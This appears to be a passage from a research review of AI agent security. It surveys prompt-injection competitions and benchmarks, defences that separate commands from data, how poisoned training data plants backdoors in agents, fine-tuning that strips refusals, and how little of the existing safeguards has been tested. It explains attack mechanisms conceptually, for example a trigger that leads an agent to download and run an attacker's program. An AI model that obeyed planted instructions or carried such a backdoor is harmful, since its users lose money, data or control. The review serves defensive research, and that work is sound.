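*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a competition held in March and April 2025 that produced much of the early evidence. Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built from 22 models about 1.8 million times, and over 60,000 of the attacks succeeded. Every model failed at least once in each of the 44 scenarios.

Many of those successes came from attacks that participants typed straight into the chat, which are not prompt injections in the sense used here. These direct attacks had a per-session success rate of 5.7%, compared with 27.1% for instructions planted in outside data. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues use the same work to chart success within ten attempts. The rate fell across models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but was still around half for the better models of 2025.

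Dziemian and colleagues ran a later competition that allowed only attacks that used planted instructions. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are low partly because, in most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, but its answer met the other conditions in only about half of those. For a user who has lost money, the 16% is the more relevant figure. However, participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually have to guess, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn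 attacks.

For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in line with the number of attempts until the competition ended, which suggests that the participants were not running out of ideas. Many attacks also worked on more than one model. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, so an attacker who can beat the strongest model can probably beat most of the others with little extra work. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

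### Success rates for the agents of 2026

Gray Swan, which hosted both competitions, now runs a benchmark built from attacks that participants submitted in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on 1,804 of these attacks, and OpenAI reports results for GPT-6 Astra on 1,810. Both sets of attacks come from the same competitions, so the results are about as comparable as any in this field. The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the stated number of tries.

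| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | Not given | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not given | Not given | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | Not given | 27.0% |

Most of the other models in Anthropic's comparison were between 24% and 53% at 15 tries. The set-ups differed slightly. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's safeguards against injection, though with its usual classifiers, and tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on.

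The 4.9% rate for Fable 5 at ten tries is not directly comparable with the rate of around half in 2025, because the two tests used different attacks and scenarios, and the older one included attacks typed by users. Comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra, gives a fairer measure of progress because each pair faced nearly the same attacks. Within a few months, the rate fell by a factor of about six between the Fable models and about three between Sol and Astra.

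Even small changes to the set of attacks greatly affect the results. On an earlier version of this benchmark, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% at 15 tries, according to The Decoder. After Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model's rate rose to 4.8%.

The results for Fable 5.1 also vary widely by kind of work. With 15 tries, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent controlled a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it used other tools. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, showed a similar pattern in a different test. VentureBeat reports that it withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when it controlled a screen without extra safeguards. A good score for coding is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely operate a desktop.

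All the attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark are static, and Anthropic warns that static tests can give a false sense of security. The same caution applies to a result The Decoder reports for Opus 5, whose browser agent withstood every attack in 129 scenarios. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's browser agent with attacks it had first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test can't show how the agent would do against an attacker who had practised on the new model.

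### Training and detection

Companies train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking in which the developer's instructions override the user's, and text from tools has no authority of its own. This works very well against users who try to override the developer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its attacking model GPT-Red, such attempts succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while instructions planted in outside material succeeded 3.77% of the time. Astra resists both kinds of attack better, but planted instructions still succeed more often, perhaps because the model can't simply ignore outside text the way it can refuse a user.

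How a model is trained seems to affect its resistance to these attacks more than its general ability does. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of graduate-level science in 2025, but Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often. OpenAI says its adversarial training preserves the model's ability to do legitimate tasks, but it gives no separate figure for any loss of usefulness.

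Training a model to resist injections does not guarantee its safety either. Meta trained its SecAlign models this way, and *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, found that they were measurably more resistant than the ordinary Llama models they came from. Participants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues still successfully attacked the largest SecAlign model.

Classifiers can look for planted instructions before the model acts on them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes one, PromptSentinel-X, that was right 98.49% of the time and raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless texts. The test had only 465 examples, so there were at most two false alarms. The examples came from a collection of known attacks, and new kinds of attack would probably be harder to recognise.

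Even a 0.5% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms when agents read a lot of documents. If a company's agents read 10,000 documents and one contains an injection, a classifier with this rate would flag about 50 harmless documents and, usually, the dangerous one. If it blocks them all, the agents miss about 50 documents they needed. If it asks a person to review each one, that person will see about 50 false alarms for every real attack and may stop looking carefully.

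Anthropic uses a probe to inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and in its coding product, Claude Code, a separate classifier can block a dangerous tool call before it runs. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks miss the same attacks. In the February test of Opus 4.6 controlling a screen, the safeguards of the time lowered the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, so most of the attacks that got past the model also got past the safeguards. A patient attacker could realistically make 200 attempts, though newer checks may do better.

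### Separating commands from data

Other designs assume that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, and they limit what it can do as a result. The best known is CaMeL, which *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) presents as a case study. It uses two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, while a quarantined model reads the outside text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a security policy.

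For the request about urgent emails, the plan might be to fetch the unread messages, have the quarantined model judge their urgency and summarise them, and show the user the result. No step marks anything as read, and the planted instruction can't add one because the model that reads it doesn't write the plan.

The misleading summary is harder to prevent. If the quarantined model reads all the messages together, the marketing email may still cause it to leave out the deadline. The plan could avoid this by having the model process each message separately, so that an email can distort only its own summary. But some requests, such as finding the best of several offers, require comparing texts from different senders.

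On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents that use tools, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks while the agent did its tasks about as well as before. This is much stronger protection than a filter could reliably provide, because CaMeL doesn't need to recognise an attack to stop it. But the protection depends on users saying in advance what they want. If someone tells the assistant to "do whatever my manager's email asks", the plan has to come from the email. The system can then either ask the user to approve each step, which takes time, or follow the email without protection.

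*CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, lists several successors and relatives of CaMeL. Two of them, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity, attach security labels to data. For example, the system might label an invoice from outside as untrusted. An account number that the agent copies from the invoice inherits the label, and a rule can then forbid payments to untrusted account numbers. The rule has the same result however the attacker words the invoice, which is why PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, developed by Microsoft, as preventing injections "deterministically". The rule would also block a payment to an honest supplier who had changed banks, until somebody checked.

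Progent controls which tools an agent may use and how. It applies least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. An assistant that summarises emails, for example, needs only permission to read them. If a planted instruction then leads it to try to mark an email as read, the email system blocks the attempt.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents with broad jobs. *INFUSE* tested adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL on agents that run commands on a computer, and neither measurably reduced the success of attacks. Progent also reduced the agents' usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models with usable measurements. At that rate, an agent that had completed 80 of 100 tasks would complete only 20 to 29. The CaMeL-style version reduced usefulness less, but it left out the quarantined model and only checked commands just before they ran.

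The result is therefore stronger evidence against these adaptations than against the original designs, as *INFUSE* acknowledges. It is still a warning to anyone who wants to add such a control to an existing agent. Permission to run commands covers a wide range of actions, so a policy that allows ordinary programming may well allow an attack too.

A system can also ask the user to confirm important actions. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to stop and ask, and tested it on workplace tasks with confusing instructions and permissions. The policy reduced the share of tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised transaction from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's share from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tests measured mistakes, not resistance to attack. The policy is more text for the model to read, so an injection that gets the model to make a payment might also get it not to ask. Payment software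 that always waits for the user's approval, whatever the model does, would not have this weakness.

The user also has to know what they are approving. An agent that has followed a planted instruction may describe the payment misleadingly, so the software, rather than the agent, should show the real amount and recipient. People still make mistakes when they see the right details. Bengio and colleagues note that people tend to trust automated systems more than they should, and frequent requests for approval probably make this worse.

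### Whether a low success rate is enough

These results are very encouraging for engineers who want to make attacks too expensive to carry out. Attack success rates fell quickly from one model to the next, and the companies that did best were still improving. Real attackers also know less about their targets than competition participants do.

But hidden instructions favour the attacker more than jailbreaks do. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. The attacker can also test emails first, using an ordinary account and a made-up inbox, and send only one that has worked. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again. The 0.1% for a single try against Fable 5.1 therefore doesn't apply to an email that has already worked on that model. If the victim's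 assistant has a similar set-up, the chance of success could be closer to one in two.

If finding such an email takes $20,000 of work and it then succeeds in 1,000 inboxes, the attack costs $20 per victim. To make this unprofitable, a company would have to make the search far more expensive or stop the email soon after the first victims report it. Banning accounts helps only while the attacker is practicing, because after that the accounts belong to the victims.

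People who think no finite set of safeguards can be complete expected something like this. They can cite the steady supply of new attacks in the competition and OpenAI's concession in December 2025, reported by The Decoder, that prompt injection may never be fully solved. But their own theory gives fairly good grounds for optimism about enforced limits, because the proof by Amer and colleagues covers agents that an attacker has already taken over, as long as the developer can list the harmful actions.

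Harmful actions are hard to list because the same action can be harmful in one inbox and helpful in another, as with marking an email as read. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work. CaMeL avoids this problem by working out what is allowed from each request, but it handles vague requests badly. Actions such as sending money to a new account or deleting a backup are much easier to list. The evidence so far supports relying on training for mistakes that a user can notice and undo, and on limits outside the model for those that they can't.

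### Building and testing agents with an enforced boundary

The most useful next step would be to build the complete designs, including the separate models, for agents that write code or control a screen. Researchers have shown that CaMeL works on AgentDojo, but the results from *INFUSE* leave open whether anything like it can work for an agent with a command line. A fair test would run a protected agent and an unprotected one on the same tasks and attacks, and report how many tasks each completed and how often each had to ask the user for help. It should include vague requests and requests to follow instructions in a document, since a benchmark without them would understate how much the boundary limits the agent's usefulness.

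Testers should also let attackers adapt to the finished system. Someone who knows that an agent uses CaMeL will try to corrupt the summary or look for a gap in the policy, rather than try to add a step to the plan. Tests should therefore count a seriously misleading answer as a success for the attacker. They should also run for several sessions, with the agent's memory and tools left in place, to catch instructions that take effect later.

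Dziemian and colleagues ask whether monitors that read a model's reasoning or internal activity could detect attacks that leave no trace in its answer. They found that planted instructions succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time when it reasoned before acting and 35% when it didn't. They couldn't test most of the other models both with and without reasoning, so their results don't show whether reasoning helps in general.

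Defences for several agents working together need the most work. Suppose one agent reads web pages and another makes payments. Each has only the permissions it needs, but if the second acts on messages from the first, instructions hidden in a web page can trigger a payment. To prevent this, text labelled as untrusted would have to keep that label when one agent passes it, or a summary of it, to another. If the agents come from different companies, those companies would need to agree on the labels and on a way to stop agents from removing them.

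In a simple test by OpenAI, agents with a browsing task could find a message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result is a large improvement, but the task gave the agents no reason to trust the board. A message from another agent working for the same user is harder to distrust, and OpenAI says its measurements don't cover communication between such agents within the same coding product.

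A better test would plant an instruction in the material that one agent reads and count the harm done by any agent in the group. As with layers of safeguards, the risk depends on how often the agents fail together. Copies of the same model probably often fail together, because wording that works on one is likely to work on the others. Researchers could measure the effect of using copies by comparing groups built from one model with groups built from several equally robust models.

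## Poisoned training data and altered model weights

An attacker who changes a model's weights can affect everything the model does from then on, whereas a prompt injection works only if the agent reads the attacker's text, either directly or from its memory. Outsiders can try to change the weights by planting material in the data a developer trains on. People who hold the weights can retrain or edit the model themselves.

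### How a backdoor links a trigger to a behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. An attacker can create one by adding documents to the training data in which the same kind of text always follows the trigger. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so training on these documents adjusts the weights to make that text more likely after the trigger. The rest of the data almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to weaken the link. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger either, so they don't reveal the backdoor.

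Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, almost regardless of how much clean text the training data contains. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

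The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. This behaviour is harmless, and researchers can measure it without further training.

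The team measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. A hundred were too few. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The same pattern appeared when the planted behaviour was switching from English to German. It also appeared when the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only if they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to that attack.

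Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start of training survives later safety training, or whether it takes more poisoned documents to make a model act dangerously than to make it produce gibberish. In the language test, the backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

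The backdoor survived. The largest agent carried out the attack at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it. Without the trigger, the agents almost never carried out the attack. The poisoned models also scored as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the backdoor.

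The main experiment on this attack used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, whereas 250 were enough in the gibberish experiment. In a separate run with the rare trigger, Hu and colleagues planted only 2,500 documents, 200 times fewer, and the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts within 32 tries. Dangerous actions that have to survive later training probably need many more documents than gibberish does. How many more is unclear, because the 1.4% comes from a single run, and the rate was only 0.8% in another run with 20 times as much poison. Nobody tested the more dangerous ordinary trigger with these smaller amounts.

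Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, the attack success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. If this trend continued, the leading models would be at considerable risk, since they have far more than 4 billion parameters.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend for a different behaviour. The researchers poisoned training data to make models prefer one company over a rival. Before instruction tuning, models of all sizes favoured the chosen company about 19 percentage points more often. After clean instruction tuning, 7.4 points of that increase remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but only 2.6 points in one with 1.3 billion. The two studies used different behaviours, poison and later training, so it is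 hard to say which trend would hold for a leading model.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training set if an attacker posted it as comments on public web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. The step that extracts text from the page kept 71.9% of the comments on those pages, and the quality filters kept 5.5% of what remained. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13%.

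At that rate, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which could be done with automated posting. Getting 500,000 documents in would take almost 400 million pages. Comments are therefore a plausible route for simple backdoors but a poor one for the agent attack at full strength, though attackers have other routes. Both page counts are rough because Graf and colleagues simulated the posting and used one openly published set of filters.

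### Detecting backdoors

Filtering out the poison is difficult because a filter that catches 99% of it may still let through enough for the attack to work. The poison in the agent experiment also included ordinary-looking documents, such as notes about software changes, which are hard for a filter to detect.

Defenders can also examine the finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for three signs of a backdoor. A poisoned model concentrates on the trigger and largely ignores the rest of the prompt. It tends to repeat pieces of its poisoned training data when prompted in a certain way. Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner extracts text the model has memorised, tests pieces of it for these signs and lists the most likely triggers.

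Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and deliberately backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and reports that it works well and raises few false alarms. Even a low false-alarm rate may be too high for a website that hosts many thousands of models because, as with filters for planted instructions, false alarms could far outnumber real detections if backdoors are rare.

The scanner also needs the weights, so customers of a closed model can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The sign based on partial triggers may not always be reliable, since Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking triggers seldom set off their backdoors. Another detection method, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), had a related problem. On a model whose trigger contained the word "deployment", it found similar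 phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the backdoor, so a defender would learn roughly what the trigger looks like but not what it does.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the model. A fixed statistical rule applied to the weights identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed on eight "penalised" models used to test an adaptive attack. In all eight, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the weights, but the rule no longer picked that part. A defender who publishes such a rule should expect attackers to train against it.

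Because detection is unreliable, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them. The enforced limits that protect agents from hidden instructions also help here, because they block forbidden actions whatever the cause.

### How further training removes refusals

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has a model can easily switch off external safeguards. A person who downloads a model therefore doesn't need to plant a backdoor to get around them. The developer can publish a classifier or watermarking software along with the weights, but the user decides whether to run it.

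Refusal training is built into the model's weights, so users can't just leave it out. But it mostly changes how the model responds to a request and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), compare the effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Further training on harmful requests paired with helpful answers makes the model more likely to comply again, and it still has the knowledge to do so.

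Fine-tuning on very little data can weaken a model's safeguards. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful examples from a public benchmark, and the attack success rate on those examples rose from 1% to 74%. For Qwen3 14B, it rose from 4% to 55%. Because they tested the models on the same requests they had trained them on, memorisation may explain part of the increase.

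Refusals can also weaken when someone edits the weights without retraining the model. Casper and colleagues list several such changes, including deleting some of the weights, merging two models and storing the weights less precisely to save memory.

Only one person has to succeed in altering a model, because they can then publish it online for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. This is a serious problem for the strategy of making attacks difficult, because later users can run a published copy without altering anything themselves. The copy also keeps working, while a jailbreak of a closed service may stop working after a few days.

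*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also accidentally make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. One likely reason is that such data often contains only helpful answers. For example, a company that trains a model on a narrow set of customer-service conversations rewards it only for answering. The company should therefore repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, even if its data contains nothing dangerous.

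Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models by uploading examples. The company trains a private version of the model and runs it on its own servers. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's service to plant backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo, including one that made it comply with harmful requests. As with the open model, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so this is weak evidence about fine-tuning services in 2026. However, Casper and colleagues still consider detecting disguised harmful data an unsolved problem. A company that misses such data can still run its classifiers on the altered model and close the customer's account.

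### Removing knowledge instead of training refusals

If a model doesn't have the dangerous knowledge, removing its refusals is less useful to an attacker. Unlearning tries to erase such knowledge from a finished model. One common method, RMU, trains the model so that dangerous text produces a random pattern of internal activity while other text produces the usual one. This takes far less computing than training a new model. But Casper and colleagues conclude that even the best unlearning methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of further training. Each step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples.

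Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the erasure last. In many versions, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning achieves less. Inventors often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. When other researchers have attacked these methods, the best have withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and the fluency of its writing.

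O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the dangerous material before training. They screened every document against a list of biological terms, and the great majority passed at once. In one version, a classifier then filtered the documents with two or more listed terms. A stricter version deleted all of those documents, about 8% of the total in the main training phase. The classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

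Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Models trained on filtered data did much worse on these questions than models trained on unfiltered data, but just as well on unrelated ones. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what post-training methods withstood.

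Filtering training data requires a developer to train the model from scratch, so it can't fix a model that people are already using. It also removes some knowledge that legitimate biologists could use. An attacker can supply the missing information in the prompt, for example by including a scientific paper. Unlearning methods helped against this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

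Filtering also works better for some subjects than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that its effects last longer when developers remove a whole field of science than when they target a niche topic or a habit such as rudeness. They also cite a test in which filtering had little effect on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Developers of AI models for biology have still relied on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms. Researchers later fine-tuned the model on some of those genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities.

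### How much an attack on the weights costs

The attack that filtering withstood would cost about $26 in computing time, assuming an Nvidia H100 chip costs $3 an hour. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. One H100 running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in under nine hours. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

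The same attack on a model 100 times larger would cost about $2,600, which a criminal group could easily afford. Collecting 300 million tokens of suitable text may be harder than paying for the chips, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. The experiment shows that filtering works much better than the alternatives, but not that it would stop an attacker with a few thousand dollars and enough suitable text.

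A newer method tries to make knowledge harder for an attacker to restore by suppressing it during training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical research text an attacker needed to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

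| Defence | Tokens to undo it, 113-million-parameter model | Tokens to undo it, 1-billion-parameter model | Increase in loss on biology questions, 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 | 0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 | 1.13 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 | 0.59 |

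The last column shows the model's loss on biology, a neighbouring subject that the developer wanted to keep. Higher loss means that the model gives the correct answer a lower probability, which indicates more damage. In the larger model, suppression was about 20 times harder to undo than filtering alone and did less damage to biology than unlearning or token filtering. Its advantage also grew with model size, although Glarou and Jaggi changed the settings of two methods slightly for the largest model.

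Even so, 2.09 million tokens is very little. By the same arithmetic as before, an H100 could undo the suppression in about half a minute. Glarou and Jaggi also ran a longer attack, after which the suppressed models kept medical knowledge out no better than models with token filtering, but still better than models with document filtering.

The two studies seem to disagree about filtering, which resisted 300 million tokens in one and failed after 100,000 in the other. This is probably mostly because they measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical research text, which a model can get better at by picking up the style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that required particular facts. The studies also differed in model size and subject. Saying that a safeguard survives a certain number of tokens therefore means little without specifying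 the ability tested and the threshold for a successful attack.

Some developers may want to restore the removed knowledge for trusted users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that a developer could train it back in fairly efficiently, but that doing so would still be quite expensive for an attacker. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to keep subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics in separate parts of one model, which a developer can include or leave out. In a model with 800 million parameters, leaving a part out worked as well as filtering the data. With this method, a developer could publish the restricted version and offer the full one only to trusted users, though the full version would need protection against theft.

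### Blocking harmful lessons with a null space

Huang and colleagues tried to let users fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes while preventing it from learning from harmful examples. During training, each example is used to calculate a correction to every weight, called the gradient, which passes backwards through the model's layers. The defence adds a layer that stops the gradient when the example is harmful.

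Inside the model, a row of numbers h represents each token. From 100 harmful examples, the developer calculates a fixed matrix W such that hW = 0 for each of them. The directions that W picks out are the "null space", which the harmful examples don't use. The added layer turns h into

(hWhᵀ)h

where hᵀ is the same row written as a column. Every term in this layer's gradient contains hW, so the gradient is zero when hW is zero, and the earlier layers learn nothing from the example. A second added layer reverses the change to h so that the model's answers stay the same. This reversal fails if hW is exactly zero, because the first layer's output is then zero too. In practice, the defence therefore makes hW very small for harmful examples and blocks the gradient whenever hW is small enough relative to h.

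In tests on two models and three sets of harmful examples, attack success after fine-tuning stayed at its original level of 1–7%. But the tests favoured the defence. For two sets, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples that the developer had used to build the defence. For the third, the developer had used half of the examples to build it and the other half to set the threshold. A real attacker would choose other data, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful examples the defence doesn't cover can gradually change the model until the block stops working.

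Covering more examples is also difficult because, as their number grows, they use more of the available directions until no useful W remains. The defence can also block harmless data. In the hardest test, it blocked 21% of safe examples for one model and 31% for the other, so the model couldn't learn from part of some honest users' data.

The method also assumes that users can't remove the added layers, which isn't true of an ordinary open-weight model. Huang and colleagues suggest merging the layers with neighbouring parts of the model so that removing them would require some retraining, but they don't present a fully tested version. Until someone does, the method is better suited to fine-tuning services, where the company keeps control of the weights.

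### What open-weight developers report

Developers of open-weight models rarely publish tests of what their models can do after an attacker retrains them. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it to be harmful before release. The technical reports for most of the others did not mention tampering tests.

One sign that this could change is a framework that Tse and colleagues wrote at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models. It recommends that open-weight developers set lower warning thresholds for dangerous abilities than closed developers do, because they lose control of a model once they release its weights. Published tampering results for the next GLM model would show much better than the framework does whether Z.ai is following this advice.

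### Testing defences against realistic attackers

Researchers should test defences against attackers with stated budgets, such as $100, $10,000 and $1 million, and count the cost of collecting data towards each budget. Outside testers would use the best attack they could find for each budget, including attacks that combine fine-tuning with documents in the prompt. They could then plot dangerous ability against money spent. A defence that holds at $100 but fails at $10,000 may still stop casual misuse. Researchers should also test suppression during training this way on larger models, measuring both how well the model answers factual questions and how well it predicts text.

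For poisoning, the most useful figure would be how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to make a larger model take a dangerous action. Researchers could repeat the agent experiment at several doses between 2,500 and 500,000 documents, with both kinds of trigger and several runs at each dose. If the number stayed near 500,000, developers could concentrate on large-scale manipulation of the web. If a few thousand were enough, they would need to know much more about where their data came from. One team should also plant backdoors for another to find, and should know how the other team's scanner works, because real attackers will probably study it too.

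Hacking is the hardest subject to filter because attackers and defenders use the same skills. *CyberDualEval* (2026) found that three open-weight models rarely refused cybersecurity requests and succeeded on 62–68% of safe ones and 59–64% of unsafe ones, so a model that is good at one kind is apparently good at the other. Isolating cybersecurity text in a model with 800 million parameters is a useful start, but tests on a model that small can't show whether a much more capable one would work out the same techniques from general programming knowledge.

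A better experiment would train two coding models large enough to find real software flaws, identical except that one's training data leaves out material about exploits. Researchers would compare how well the models fix bugs and attack test systems, then measure how much fine-tuning the filtered model needs to catch up. If it needs very little, developers should stop relying on filtering to prevent hacking. If it remains worse at attacking but fixes bugs equally well, filtering would give defenders a rare advantage.

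Every developer of a leading open-weight model should also run a standard worst-case test before release. Testers would fine-tune the model for harm with the strongest known methods and compare it with existing open models fine-tuned the same way. The difference is the extra danger the release would create. Since open models trail closed ones by only a few months in some fields, the test must be quick enough to fit into a normal release schedule, and the developer must be willing to delay the release if the result is bad.

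## How far safeguards have been tested

Others besides developers of open-weight models rely on safeguards without much evidence that they work. Truong-Le and colleagues' November 2026 review of attacks on agents paired each attack with the safeguards its sources had linked to it. For 58% of these pairings, the sources contained no direct test of the safeguard against the attack.

### Attacks on agents and the safeguards against them

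Truong-Le and colleagues screened 186 papers, security advisories and incident reports available by July 2026 and kept 98, in which they found 284 attacks and 452 safeguards. They counted two attacks separately only if the attacks worked differently or needed a different target or route into the agent, so rewording an attack did not add to the total.

The list pairs a safeguard with an attack if a source said the safeguard would help against that attack or tested it in an experiment. The sources had directly tested 278 of the 660 pairings (42%), and the team rated how much protection the safeguard gave in each of those.

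| Rating | Criterion | Pairings | Share of tested pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Addresses the attack's core mechanism, and few attacks still succeed | 32 | 11.5% |
| Partial | Clearly reduces success or damage, but leaves important ways around it | 107 | 38.5% |
| Limited | Weak, indirect, easily broken or dependent on special assumptions | 139 | 50.0% |

Fewer than 5% of the 660 pairings have strong evidence, and even a strong rating applies only under the conditions of the experiment.

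Several of the defences rated as limited were simple. The AgentPoison attack plants text in the documents that an agent searches, and neither filtering out text with unusual perplexity nor rewording the agent's search queries helped much against it. The BadAgent attack fine-tunes a backdoor into the model, and further training on clean data did little to remove it.

The tested pairings are not a random sample. Researchers have a reason to test a new attack on defences it can beat, and a new defence against attacks it can stop. It is hard to tell which bias is larger, so the untested safeguards could be better or worse than the tested ones. The 42% also excludes attacks for which nobody has proposed a defence, because those attacks have no pairings.

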